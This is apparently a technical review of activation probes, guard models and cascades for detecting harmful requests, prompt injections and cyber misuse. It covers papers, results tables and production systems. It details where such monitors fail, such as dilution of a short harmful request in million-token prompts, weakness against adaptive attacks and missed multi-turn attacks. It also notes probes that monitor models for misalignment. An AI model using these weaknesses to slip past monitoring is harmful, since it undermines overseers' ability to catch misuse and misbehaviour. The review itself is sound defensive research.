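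*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the test on 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts, including two datasets of harmless tool use, xLAM and APIGen-MT. A linear probe at a single position again caught every attack in InjecAgent. But when each harmless dataset was held out instead, the probe flagged 93% of xLAM and more than 99% of APIGen-MT.

Two designs that read every token of the user's message each flagged less than 1% of the ordinary tool use in xLAM, but 97% of that in APIGen-MT. One caught only 56% of the attacks in InjecAgent, and the other only 7%. So none of the designs reliably separated attacks through tools from ordinary tool use.

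### Good ranking with poor detection

There are two ways in which a good AUC can go with poor detection at a fixed threshold.

A detector's scores may all be shifted up or down on a new dataset. Suppose the harmful prompts score between 0.1 and 0.4 and the harmless ones below 0.05. The AUC is a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 catches none of the harmful prompts. Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset. An operator could adjust the threshold, but would need labelled examples from the new dataset to do so.

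The other problem is that a few high-scoring harmless prompts have little effect on the AUC and a large effect on the threshold. Suppose that 5% of harmless prompts score above four fifths of the harmful ones, while the rest score below all the harmful ones. Only 4% of the harmful-harmless pairs are then in the wrong order, so the AUC is

$$1 - 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.96$$

To keep false alarms to 1% of harmless prompts, the operator has to set the threshold above the scores of most of that 5%. The detector then catches only the highest-scoring fifth of the harmful prompts.

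The linear probe in *Latent Undertow* also did worse on unfamiliar datasets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 97.4% of harmful prompts from familiar datasets, but an average of 38.9% from the seven held-out datasets that contained both harmful and harmless prompts, ranging from under 1% to 94%. David and colleagues reset the threshold for every dataset, so an overall shift in scores can't explain the drop. The lowest figures are uncertain because one of these datasets is 99% malicious and has few harmless prompts for setting a threshold.

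### When attacks are rare

Even a false-positive rate of 1% can be far too high. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 80% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones. A million prompts then include 100 harmful ones. The detector catches 80 of these and raises 9,999 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{80}{80 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.8\%$$

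More than 99% of the alarms are false, although the detector makes the right decision about 99% of the time. For half the alarms to be correct, it could flag at most 80 harmless prompts in the million, or 0.008%. The published tests are too small to measure such a low rate well, because a detector that good would flag, on average, fewer than one prompt in a dataset of 10,000 harmless ones.

Fomin's probe flagged 6.8% of prompts in the purely harmless datasets at its ordinary threshold and 3.7% at a stricter one. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, a blog post about the study, therefore recommends using the probe as part of a larger system rather than alone. A first detector that flags 1% of traffic can be useful if a slower, more accurate one checks those prompts, but the second detector can't catch harmful prompts that the first one missed.

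### The search for a cause

The gap may arise because probes learn to recognise datasets. They could do this, since a classifier using sparse-autoencoder features from Llama identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

To look for features that work only because of a particular dataset, Fomin compared each feature's weight in a probe trained on all the data, $w_j$, with its weight after leaving out dataset $i$, $w_j^{(-i)}$. The feature's retention is the lowest ratio over all the datasets:

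$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature has a weight of 2 in the full probe and 0.4 in the probe trained without the password dataset, its retention is at most 0.2, which means most of its apparent value came from that dataset. A negative retention means the feature counts towards harm in one probe and against it in the other.

Fomin took the 50 features with the largest weights in each model and classed those with a retention below 0.5 as dependent on particular datasets. This gave 14 features in Llama (28%) and 22 in Gemma (44%). The cut-off is arbitrary, and for Llama a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% while 0.7 gives 56%. Six of the 14 Llama features were also much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so simply checking when they are active would have made them look useful.

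Removing the 14 features barely changed the average AUC on the held-out datasets with both kinds of prompt, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin suggests that other features compensated, and doesn't claim that the 14 caused the gap. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, so many others could reveal which dataset a prompt came from.

Seven standard remedies also failed, changing overall performance by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. One trained the classifier while penalising information that reveals which dataset a prompt came from. Others gave more weight to small datasets or balanced the types of attack. Fomin tried a limited range of settings, so better-tuned versions might work better.

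The worst of the seven removed the 16 directions in the hidden state that best distinguished the datasets. Detection rose by 21 points on LLMail but fell by 34 on InjecAgent, and was slightly lower overall. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify datasets seem to overlap with those that help detect attacks.

Mosscap differs from the other datasets partly because its prompts try to extract a password, which is also what makes them malicious. A method that removes everything distinctive about a dataset will therefore remove some of the evidence of harm. This may be why the gap is hard to close by adjusting the probe, and why adding more varied data might work better.

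### Probes and guard models

Fomin compared the probe with three detectors that use only text: Llama Guard 3; PromptGuard 2, a much smaller Meta model for detecting jailbreaks and injections; and Llama 3.1 8B itself, prompted to classify the input as safe or unsafe.

For a fair comparison, the probe's threshold has to give the same false-positive rate as the other detector. These are the shares of attacks caught, in percent:

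| Detector | Harmless flagged | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in text | Injections in tool results | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | – | 100.0 |
| Probe | 0.4 | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 24.3 | 11.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | – | 15.2 |
| Probe | 3.0 | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 87.9 | 54.1 |
| Prompted Llama | 4.4 | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 21.5 | 31.8 |
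| Probe | 4.4 | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 94.5 | 63.4 |

The probe did better than Llama Guard and the prompted model on injections but worse on plainly harmful requests. PromptGuard beat the probe on three of the four kinds of attack it could process. The dashes mark attacks that the two guard models couldn't process because their input format has no place for tools.

The probe's advantage on injections in text therefore disappears at the lowest false-positive rate. Fomin writes in the introduction that probes lead all three detectors on these attacks at equal false-positive rates, but PromptGuard caught 37% and the probe 21%. The company also overstates the result in its blog post, where it writes that the prompted model did worse in every category. In the company's own table, the prompted model caught 85% of harmful requests and the probe at most 70%.

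PromptGuard's perfect score on password extraction may overstate how well it detects these attacks. Every prompt in that category came with the same standing instruction to protect a password, and PromptGuard's input included that instruction. It might also have flagged a harmless question with the same instruction attached, but the study didn't test this.

When the detector is a prompted model, its performance depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. In a test of four versions, the prompts caught between 11% and 93% of injections. The version that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless prompts. The best practical version, which included three worked examples, caught 46% of injections and flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts, whereas the probe caught 68% of injections at about the same false-positive rate.

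The prompted model was a small one from 2024. A leading model of late 2026 would probably be a much better judge, but running it on every prompt would cost far more than running a probe. The comparison also favors the probe, because its training data usually included other datasets with the same kind of attack.

Guard models have trouble with new data too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy of the tested models on public benchmarks, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on 145 newly written prompts. The new prompts may have been harder, but Qwen3Guard's large drop could also mean that its training fitted the public benchmarks too closely.

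### Asking for a classification at the end

Because the choice of position matters so much, David and Fomin tried to create a better one by adding an instruction and placing the probe at its end. Asking for a classification in that instruction improved the AUC, even with the meaningless labels "A" and "B".

The model processes the 29-token instruction on a temporary branch, which the software discards before the model answers, so the answer the user gets doesn't change. This adds little computation because the model doesn't have to reprocess the prompt.

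The test used 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and held out each one in turn. The "malicious" and "benign" instruction improved the AUC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gains came where the probe had been weakest. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the AUC for HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91. This is partly because an AUC of 0.98 has little room to improve.

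The labels matter more when false alarms have to be rare. These are three of the Llama results, with the share caught at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Dataset | AUC: no instruction, A/B, malicious/benign | Caught (%): no instruction, A/B, malicious/benign |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.81, 0.90, 0.91 | 24, 5, 45 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.92, 0.95, 0.96 | 18, 11, 43 |
| AdvBench | 0.98, 0.98, 1.00 | 78, 37, 94 |

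With the labels "A" and "B", the AUC for HarmBench rose by 9 points, but the share of prompts caught fell from 24% to 5%. An operator who chose the instruction by AUC alone could make the detector much worse. Naming the real classes improved both measures. On Gemma 4 12B, both pairs of labels raised the share caught, by an average of 18 points with "A" and "B" and 24 points with the real classes.

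Results at such a strict threshold are noisy, and they seem to depend on the exact wording of the added text. In *Latent Undertow*, adding neutral text after the prompt raised the share caught on Llama from 38.9% to 47.2%. In David and Fomin's test on the same model, an instruction that only asked it to read the message carefully lowered the share caught by an average of 9 points.

The labels "A" and "B" name no concept. If the added text makes the model gather information at the last token, as Tillman and Mossing suggested, the text doesn't have to name the concept to improve the ranking. Asking for a decision may be enough, though what the decision is about can still matter. On Llama, an instruction to classify the message's grammar raised the AUC by 2.0 points, while one to classify its length lowered it by 1.6.

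These results give limited support to the position claim. The added words, like the template markers, are the same for every prompt, so one token can hold enough information from the user's message for a fairly accurate reading of it. But the researchers added that token, and the model might not have collected the information in one place without it. The reading therefore doesn't show that the model had already classified the message.

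The instruction helped less on Qwen3.5 9B, where the AUC barely improved. David and Fomin point out that the Qwen probe was already good without the instruction, with an average AUC of about 0.94, compared with 0.90 on Llama. That can't be the whole explanation, because at a false-positive rate of 1% the Qwen probe caught only about 30% of malicious prompts without the instruction. This left plenty of room to improve, yet the instruction added just 4.5 points. David and Fomin also ran Qwen in its thinking mode and Llama without one, so they couldn't tell whether the model or the mode made the difference.

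Probes at a single position improved, and probes that combine all the tokens of the prompt usually did too, by an average of 0.4 to 4.5 points at the main layer tested in each model. The best instruction varied between probe designs.

### Other subjects, languages and versions of the model

Probes transfer better in some tests on other subjects, but they show the same weakness at strict thresholds there. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. This differs from detecting harmful requests, since a question about a medical emergency is high-stakes but legitimate.

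The researchers trained the probes on about 8,000 short texts that GPT-4o wrote in four languages, with varied tones and styles. They used a word-counting classifier to remove texts that were too easy to sort by vocabulary. They tested the probes on Llama 3.3 70B with six outside datasets that included medical notes, tool use and ordinary chat. The average AUC was above 0.91, far higher than a word-counting classifier's.

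At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best prompted or fine-tuned language model. The test was also easier than real use would be, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the researchers left out conversations that it found ambiguous.

McKenzie and colleagues held back two of the six datasets completely while designing the probes. On one, a collection of multilingual attack prompts, the probes beat every other method except those based on Llama 3.3 70B. On the other, about mental health, the probes did worse than almost every other method, and the researchers don't know why.

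A probe did clearly better on a new dataset after the researchers continued training it on 32 labelled conversations from the same source. With more examples, it overtook the best prompted model. This suggests that the original hidden states contained the necessary information and that the probe needed to learn how the new data differed. The extra training takes little effort for anyone who can label a sample of their own traffic.

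Even after training on varied data, the probe could still misclassify a prompt because of a single word. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency".

McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes as a first filter, because a probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a separate language model. They sent the conversations with the most uncertain probe scores to a second model and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the second model, checking 40% of conversations worked as well as having that model check all of them. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the best share to check could be very different where such conversations are rare.

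Changing the language or format is a milder test. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on GPT-4o to detect harassment and violence in English passages, then tested them on other languages. They also tested transfer between single messages and longer conversations. Among probes that did equally well on familiar passages, adding a question about the concept either improved performance on unfamiliar ones or made no difference.

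Probes on sparse-autoencoder features transferred worse than ordinary probes in two of the four comparisons, particularly between languages. So features that are easier to interpret don't necessarily generalize better. But the full test set had only 522 passages for each concept, and the researchers split it further by language and format, so small differences are weak evidence.

A detector can also become outdated when the model changes, even if the prompts stay the same. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), existing probes mostly keep working when a model's weights are stored with less precision to save memory, but they often become unreliable when a small set of weights is fine-tuned. Usually the information is still in the hidden states but no longer lies along the direction that the probe reads. Realigning the hidden states can sometimes repair the probe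 without new labels. The paper recommends testing probes again after any change to the model's weights.

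## Can a detector find a few harmful tokens in a very long prompt?

Some models accept prompts of a million tokens, enough for several code repositories, and a harmful request might take up only 20 tokens. Probes can find such a request, but their success depends heavily on the pooling rule, which combines many tokens into one verdict. In tests at Google, some pooling rules missed nearly all the harmful requests in very long prompts, while others found nearly all of them but also flagged many harmless prompts.

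### Dilution and false alarms

Suppose that a probe scores every token and flags a prompt if the combined score is above zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the 20 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each, and the other 899,980 tokens, all ordinary code, score −1. The mean is

$$\frac{20 \times 5 - 899{,}980 \times 1}{900{,}000} \approx -0.9999$$

and the probe misses the request. With only 80 tokens of code around the same request, the mean would be +0.2 and the probe would catch it. The maximum is 5 in both cases, so a probe that used the maximum would catch both.

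However, a single mistake is enough to trigger the maximum rule. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above zero, the probability of flagging a harmless prompt of this length is

$$1 - (1 - 0.000001)^{900{,}000} \approx 0.59$$

The probe would flag 0.01% of harmless prompts that are 100 tokens long. To flag only 1% of the long ones, it could misclassify at most about one token in 90 million. Mistakes aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. They tend to cluster in the same prompts, so the true share of prompts flagged is somewhat lower than this calculation suggests.

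### Four pooling rules

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several rules in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). In most of their probes, a small neural network first converts the hidden state of token $j$ into a shorter vector $y_j$. The token's score is the product of $y_j$ and a learned vector $v$. The probes typically have 10 or 20 sets of learned vectors, called heads, and add up their results. The formulas below are for one head.

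Mean pooling gives all $n$ tokens the same weight:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v \cdot y_j$$

It works if harmful content makes up a reasonable share of the prompt, however long the prompt is.

Attention pooling uses a second learned vector, $q$, to give some tokens more weight than others:

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

This lets the probe detect harm concentrated in a few tokens, but only if their weights are large enough to outweigh all the other tokens. Suppose that $q \cdot y_j$ is 8 for the harmful tokens in the example and 0 for the rest. Each harmful token then gets about 2,981 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the result is 4.9. In the prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.63, and the probe misses the request. Training only on short prompts does little to push the probe toward larger weights.

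The same problem is visible when the probe runs token by token. Kramár and colleagues show that the software can update the weighted average $A$ without storing earlier tokens:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}\,(v \cdot y_{n+1} - A_n)$$

Here $\beta_{n+1}$ is the new token's share of the total weight so far. With the same invented numbers, a harmful token that follows 980 ordinary ones has a share of 75% and changes the average a lot. After 899,980 ordinary tokens, its share is 0.3%.

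Maximum pooling, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, keeps only the highest score:

$$\max_{j}\; v \cdot y_j$$

Additional harmless tokens can't dilute this score, but the rule relies on a single token being enough evidence.

Rolling-window pooling calculates an attention-weighted average within each run of $w$ neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result:

$$\max_{t}\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

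The researchers averaged token scores over windows of 10 tokens, which suits harm that extends over several tokens in a row. With equal weights, a window with one stray token at +5 and nine at −1 averages −0.4 and raises no alarm, while a window of ten harmful tokens at +5 averages 5.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a moving average from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. At each token, the probe averages the new score with the previous moving average, and it uses the highest moving average as its verdict. This gives little protection against stray tokens, because one score of +5 after a long run of −1 scores raises the moving average to 2.

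### Testing the rules on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used about 3,200 training prompts. None were long, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns. They trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting values and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation prompts.

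The long test prompts combined short requests with code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the request came before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. The results combine these positions, so they don't show whether a request in the middle is harder to find.

The researchers combined the error rates into one figure, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count most. Their formula lists a weight for each dataset, but the published figures match a version that first averages the datasets of each kind:

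$$\text{error} = \frac{50a + 5m + 2h}{57}$$

Here $a$ is the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, $m$ is the share of attacks missed, and $h$ is the false-positive rate on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. A one-point increase in $a$ raises the overall error as much as a ten-point increase in $m$. This weighting is reasonable if attacks are rare, but it allows a probe to miss most long attacks and still have a low overall error.

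These are the main results, in percent:

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| Maximum | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 | 38.1 |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 21.9 |
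| Rolling window (selected) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The mean and attention probes caught most short attacks and missed most long ones, as the dilution example predicts. Most of the rates for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts. If that was the size, the attention probe missed 203 attacks and the selected rolling-window probe missed 7. The paper says the researchers replaced attention pooling because it flagged too many long prompts, but in these results the attention probe missed attacks and flagged no harmless long prompts.

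The maximum-based probes raised false alarms partly because the researchers had chosen their thresholds using only short prompts. When the researchers gave missed attacks a fifth as much weight, the thresholds became stricter. The probe that used attention in training and the maximum afterwards then flagged 3.8% of long harmless prompts instead of 44%, and it still missed only 2.2% of long attacks. But it missed 24% of short attacks, up from 8%. An operator might do better with a separate threshold for long prompts.

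Training on long prompts also solved most of the problem for the attention probe, but it cost 22 times as much. The hidden states for prompts of up to a million tokens don't all fit in the processors' memory, so the software has to keep moving them in and out. The rolling-window probe was nearly as accurate after training only on short prompts.

An automated search found another design that did about as well. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the best ones, generated about 2,500 probes. The best one uses both the highest and the lowest value over all tokens. It missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. Its weighted error was 2.5%, too close to the rolling-window probe's error to say which probe is better.

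In Kramár and colleagues' main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have a lower weighted error than every probe, although the paper says that one version of the rolling-window probe outperforms all the language models tested. Several probes outperform the Gemini models when missed attacks count for less, so the ranking depends on how much weight an operator gives each kind of mistake. Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as querying one of these models.

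### Conversations and security questions

Harm that develops over several turns was still hard to detect after the problem of length was solved. In the multi-turn attacks, a conversation starts innocently or ambiguously and gradually becomes malicious. The selected probe missed 26% of these attacks and flagged 11% of similar conversations that stayed harmless. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and flagged 20%.

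The moving average missed only 5% of these attacks, but it flagged 75% of the harmless conversations. This false-positive rate is uncertain because it appears to come from a test set of only 61 conversations, where each one changes the rate by 1.6 points.

Through attention, a late token's hidden state can reflect what the user asked several turns before, so a window of ten tokens may still catch harm that builds up over a whole conversation. The lack of multi-turn training data may matter more than the size of the window.

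Single questions about security also caused false alarms. The test included harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a well-known data breach. The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged 7% of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14%, and the smaller Flash Lite flagged 26%. Security is one of the hardest subjects for a detector because defensive and offensive requests share a vocabulary and often ask for the same technical facts.

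Attacks that adapt to the defence remain unsolved for both the probes and the prompted models.

### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, which, like McKenzie and colleagues' first filter, passes the probe's uncertain cases to a larger model. It compares the probe's score $s$ with two thresholds:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \leq \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the larger model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \geq \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

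Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the larger model, which uses more compute. The two thresholds can be at different distances from the probe's decision boundary. If the probe's low scores are more reliable than its high ones, for example, the operator can accept more of the low ones without using the larger model.

A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the larger model had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, although one passage in the appendix gives the figure as 3%. Sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, presumably because Flash misclassified some that the probe had classified correctly.

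The cascade's advantage over either detector alone is uncertain because the error bars overlap. The researchers also used the test results to choose the best share of prompts to pass to the larger model, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it would on new data. The saving in compute is much more certain. If the probe classifies 92% of a million prompts on its own, the larger model has to process only 80,000.

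### Can an averaging detector score single tokens?

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a detector that averages over all tokens but can also score each token separately. For every layer, the researchers average a text's hidden states and train a linear probe on the result. The training penalises large weights, which pushes most of them towards zero. The researchers then keep the hidden-state dimensions with the largest weights and call these safety neurons.

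Layers whose probes did better on validation data count for more. If $f_l$ is the F1 score of the probe on layer $l$, the layer's weight is

$$\alpha_l = \frac{f_l - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

For example, if the scores range from 70% to 80%, a layer at 75% has a weight of 0.5 and the worst layer, at 70%, has a weight of 0. SIREN multiplies the selected numbers by these weights, joins them into one list and passes it to a small neural network, which classifies the prompt as harmful or harmless.

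In Llama 3.2 1B, SIREN reached an average F1 score of 84.0% with just 571 of about 32,700 numbers, and 85.8% with 4,214. But the penalty favours small sets and may keep only one of several numbers that carry the same information, so this result doesn't show that the model represents harm in only 571 places.

On seven collections of prompts and answers, SIREN's average F1 scores were between 85.6% and 86.7%, compared with 70.7% to 83.4% for guard models built on the same language models. SIREN had trained on other examples from those collections, so it had an advantage if the guard models had not. Its result on Think, a new benchmark, is more informative. Think consists of reasoning traces and answers that three reasoning models wrote in response to harmful prompts, and human annotators marked the unsafe ones. SIREN's F1 score on Think was on average 11.2 points higher than that of the guard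 model with 8 billion parameters.

SIREN can also monitor a text while a model writes it, by averaging over the tokens so far. On Think, it caught more unsafe traces than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model designed for this purpose, whether the researchers checked at the end of the unsafe passage or up to 256 tokens later. This test used only unsafe traces, so it didn't measure false alarms. It also didn't include extremely long texts, where a short harmful passage after hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens would barely change SIREN's average.

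To score a single token, Jiao and colleagues skip the averaging and apply the same neural network to that token alone. They argue that this works because a whole text's score is based on an average of signals from its tokens. With a linear classifier, the score of the average would equal the average of the token scores. SIREN's final classifier isn't linear, so the two can differ, and it wasn't trained on the hidden states of single tokens.

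The evidence for these token scores is a word cloud of the 250 safest and 250 most harmful tokens, with no comparison to tokens that people had marked as harmful. The scores might help show where to look, but they aren't yet good evidence of which tokens made a text harmful.

### Learning where the harm is

A detector trained on labels for whole texts may never learn to locate the harmful part. Alfano, Stein and colleagues tested this at Reflection AI, which makes the language model Beam, and reported the results in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). They collected sessions in which AI agents used tools. Many of the sessions included requests for help with cyberattacks. The median training session had 18,600 tokens and the longest had about 221,000. A language model divided each session into chunks, such as a request or an action, and labelled each chunk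 harmful or harmless.

The researchers trained pairs of probes that were identical except for their labels. One probe in each pair learned from a label for every chunk, and the other from a single label for the whole session. They measured performance with a version of the AUC that has the usual scale but covers only false-positive rates below 10%. These are the results for one pair:

| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful help from the model | Recognising harmful sessions |
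|---|---|---|---|
| Each chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| Whole session | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

The probe trained on session labels was slightly better at recognising that a session contained harm, but much worse at locating the harm within it. The other two pairs gave similar results. These results are another reason to be cautious about SIREN's token scores, since SIREN also learned from labels for whole texts.

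The final detector, Iris Cyber Probe, keeps a running summary of 128 numbers and updates it at every token. It scored 0.884 at locating harm, compared with 0.835 for a probe that scored each token's hidden state separately and 0.786 for attention pooling. Attention pooling may have done worst because an average over everything so far can stay high after a harmful request, even when the model's reply is a refusal. The three differed by at most 0.02 at recognising harmful sessions.

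At its more sensitive setting, Iris caught 93% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions. Its first alarm came during the first harmful chunk in 56% of harmful sessions, before it in 10% and after it in 28%. It raised no alarm in the remaining 6%. It flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% of the chunks in harmless sessions. Some of these flags may be correct, because many of the flagged chunks the researchers reviewed seemed harmful despite being labeled harmless.

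Iris flags a session as soon as one token's score crosses the threshold, so it also uses a maximum rule. Yet it flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens. Alfano and colleagues had trained it on long sessions and set the threshold to flag few whole sessions, which probably explains why it avoided the false alarms of Google's maximum-based probes. Coding sessions are also easier to classify than harmless security work. Iris flagged 6.9% of harmless sessions from real deployments.

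### Detectors in production

Google runs probes for cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed these probes, but they don't say which design Google chose.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's current design. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system, and no single attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence that the system resists attacks that work on everything, but it would still have passed the test if an attack had succeeded on seven of the eight questions.

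*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest on LessWrong, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use cascades that start with a probe. It also says probes have "production-ready jailbreak robustness", which is too strong a claim for Google's probes, given their results against adaptive attacks.

The companies have published different solutions to the pooling problem, which Alfano and colleagues compare:

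| Company | How the probe combines tokens | What each training label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rolling or moving average | One turn |
| Google | Attention within windows, then the maximum | Whole conversation |
| OpenAI | Attention that gives older tokens less weight | One turn |
| Reflection AI | Running summary | One chunk |

No study compares all four on the same model and data. Alfano and colleagues tested designs related to the others, but they didn't reproduce the companies' systems.

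OpenAI also uses probes internally to monitor its own models for misbehaviour. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes them as the bottom layer of a system, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. According to SecurityWeek, the probes check every token the model writes. Checking a model's output has the same problem with false alarms as searching a user's prompt for a harmful request, because an agent can write a very large number of tokens.

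Companies have a growing reason to use hidden states for monitoring. Anthropic's researchers expect written reasoning to become less useful for detecting problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

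Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate hidden states into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgement may not apply to the probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which have the much narrower task of scoring one kind of harm.
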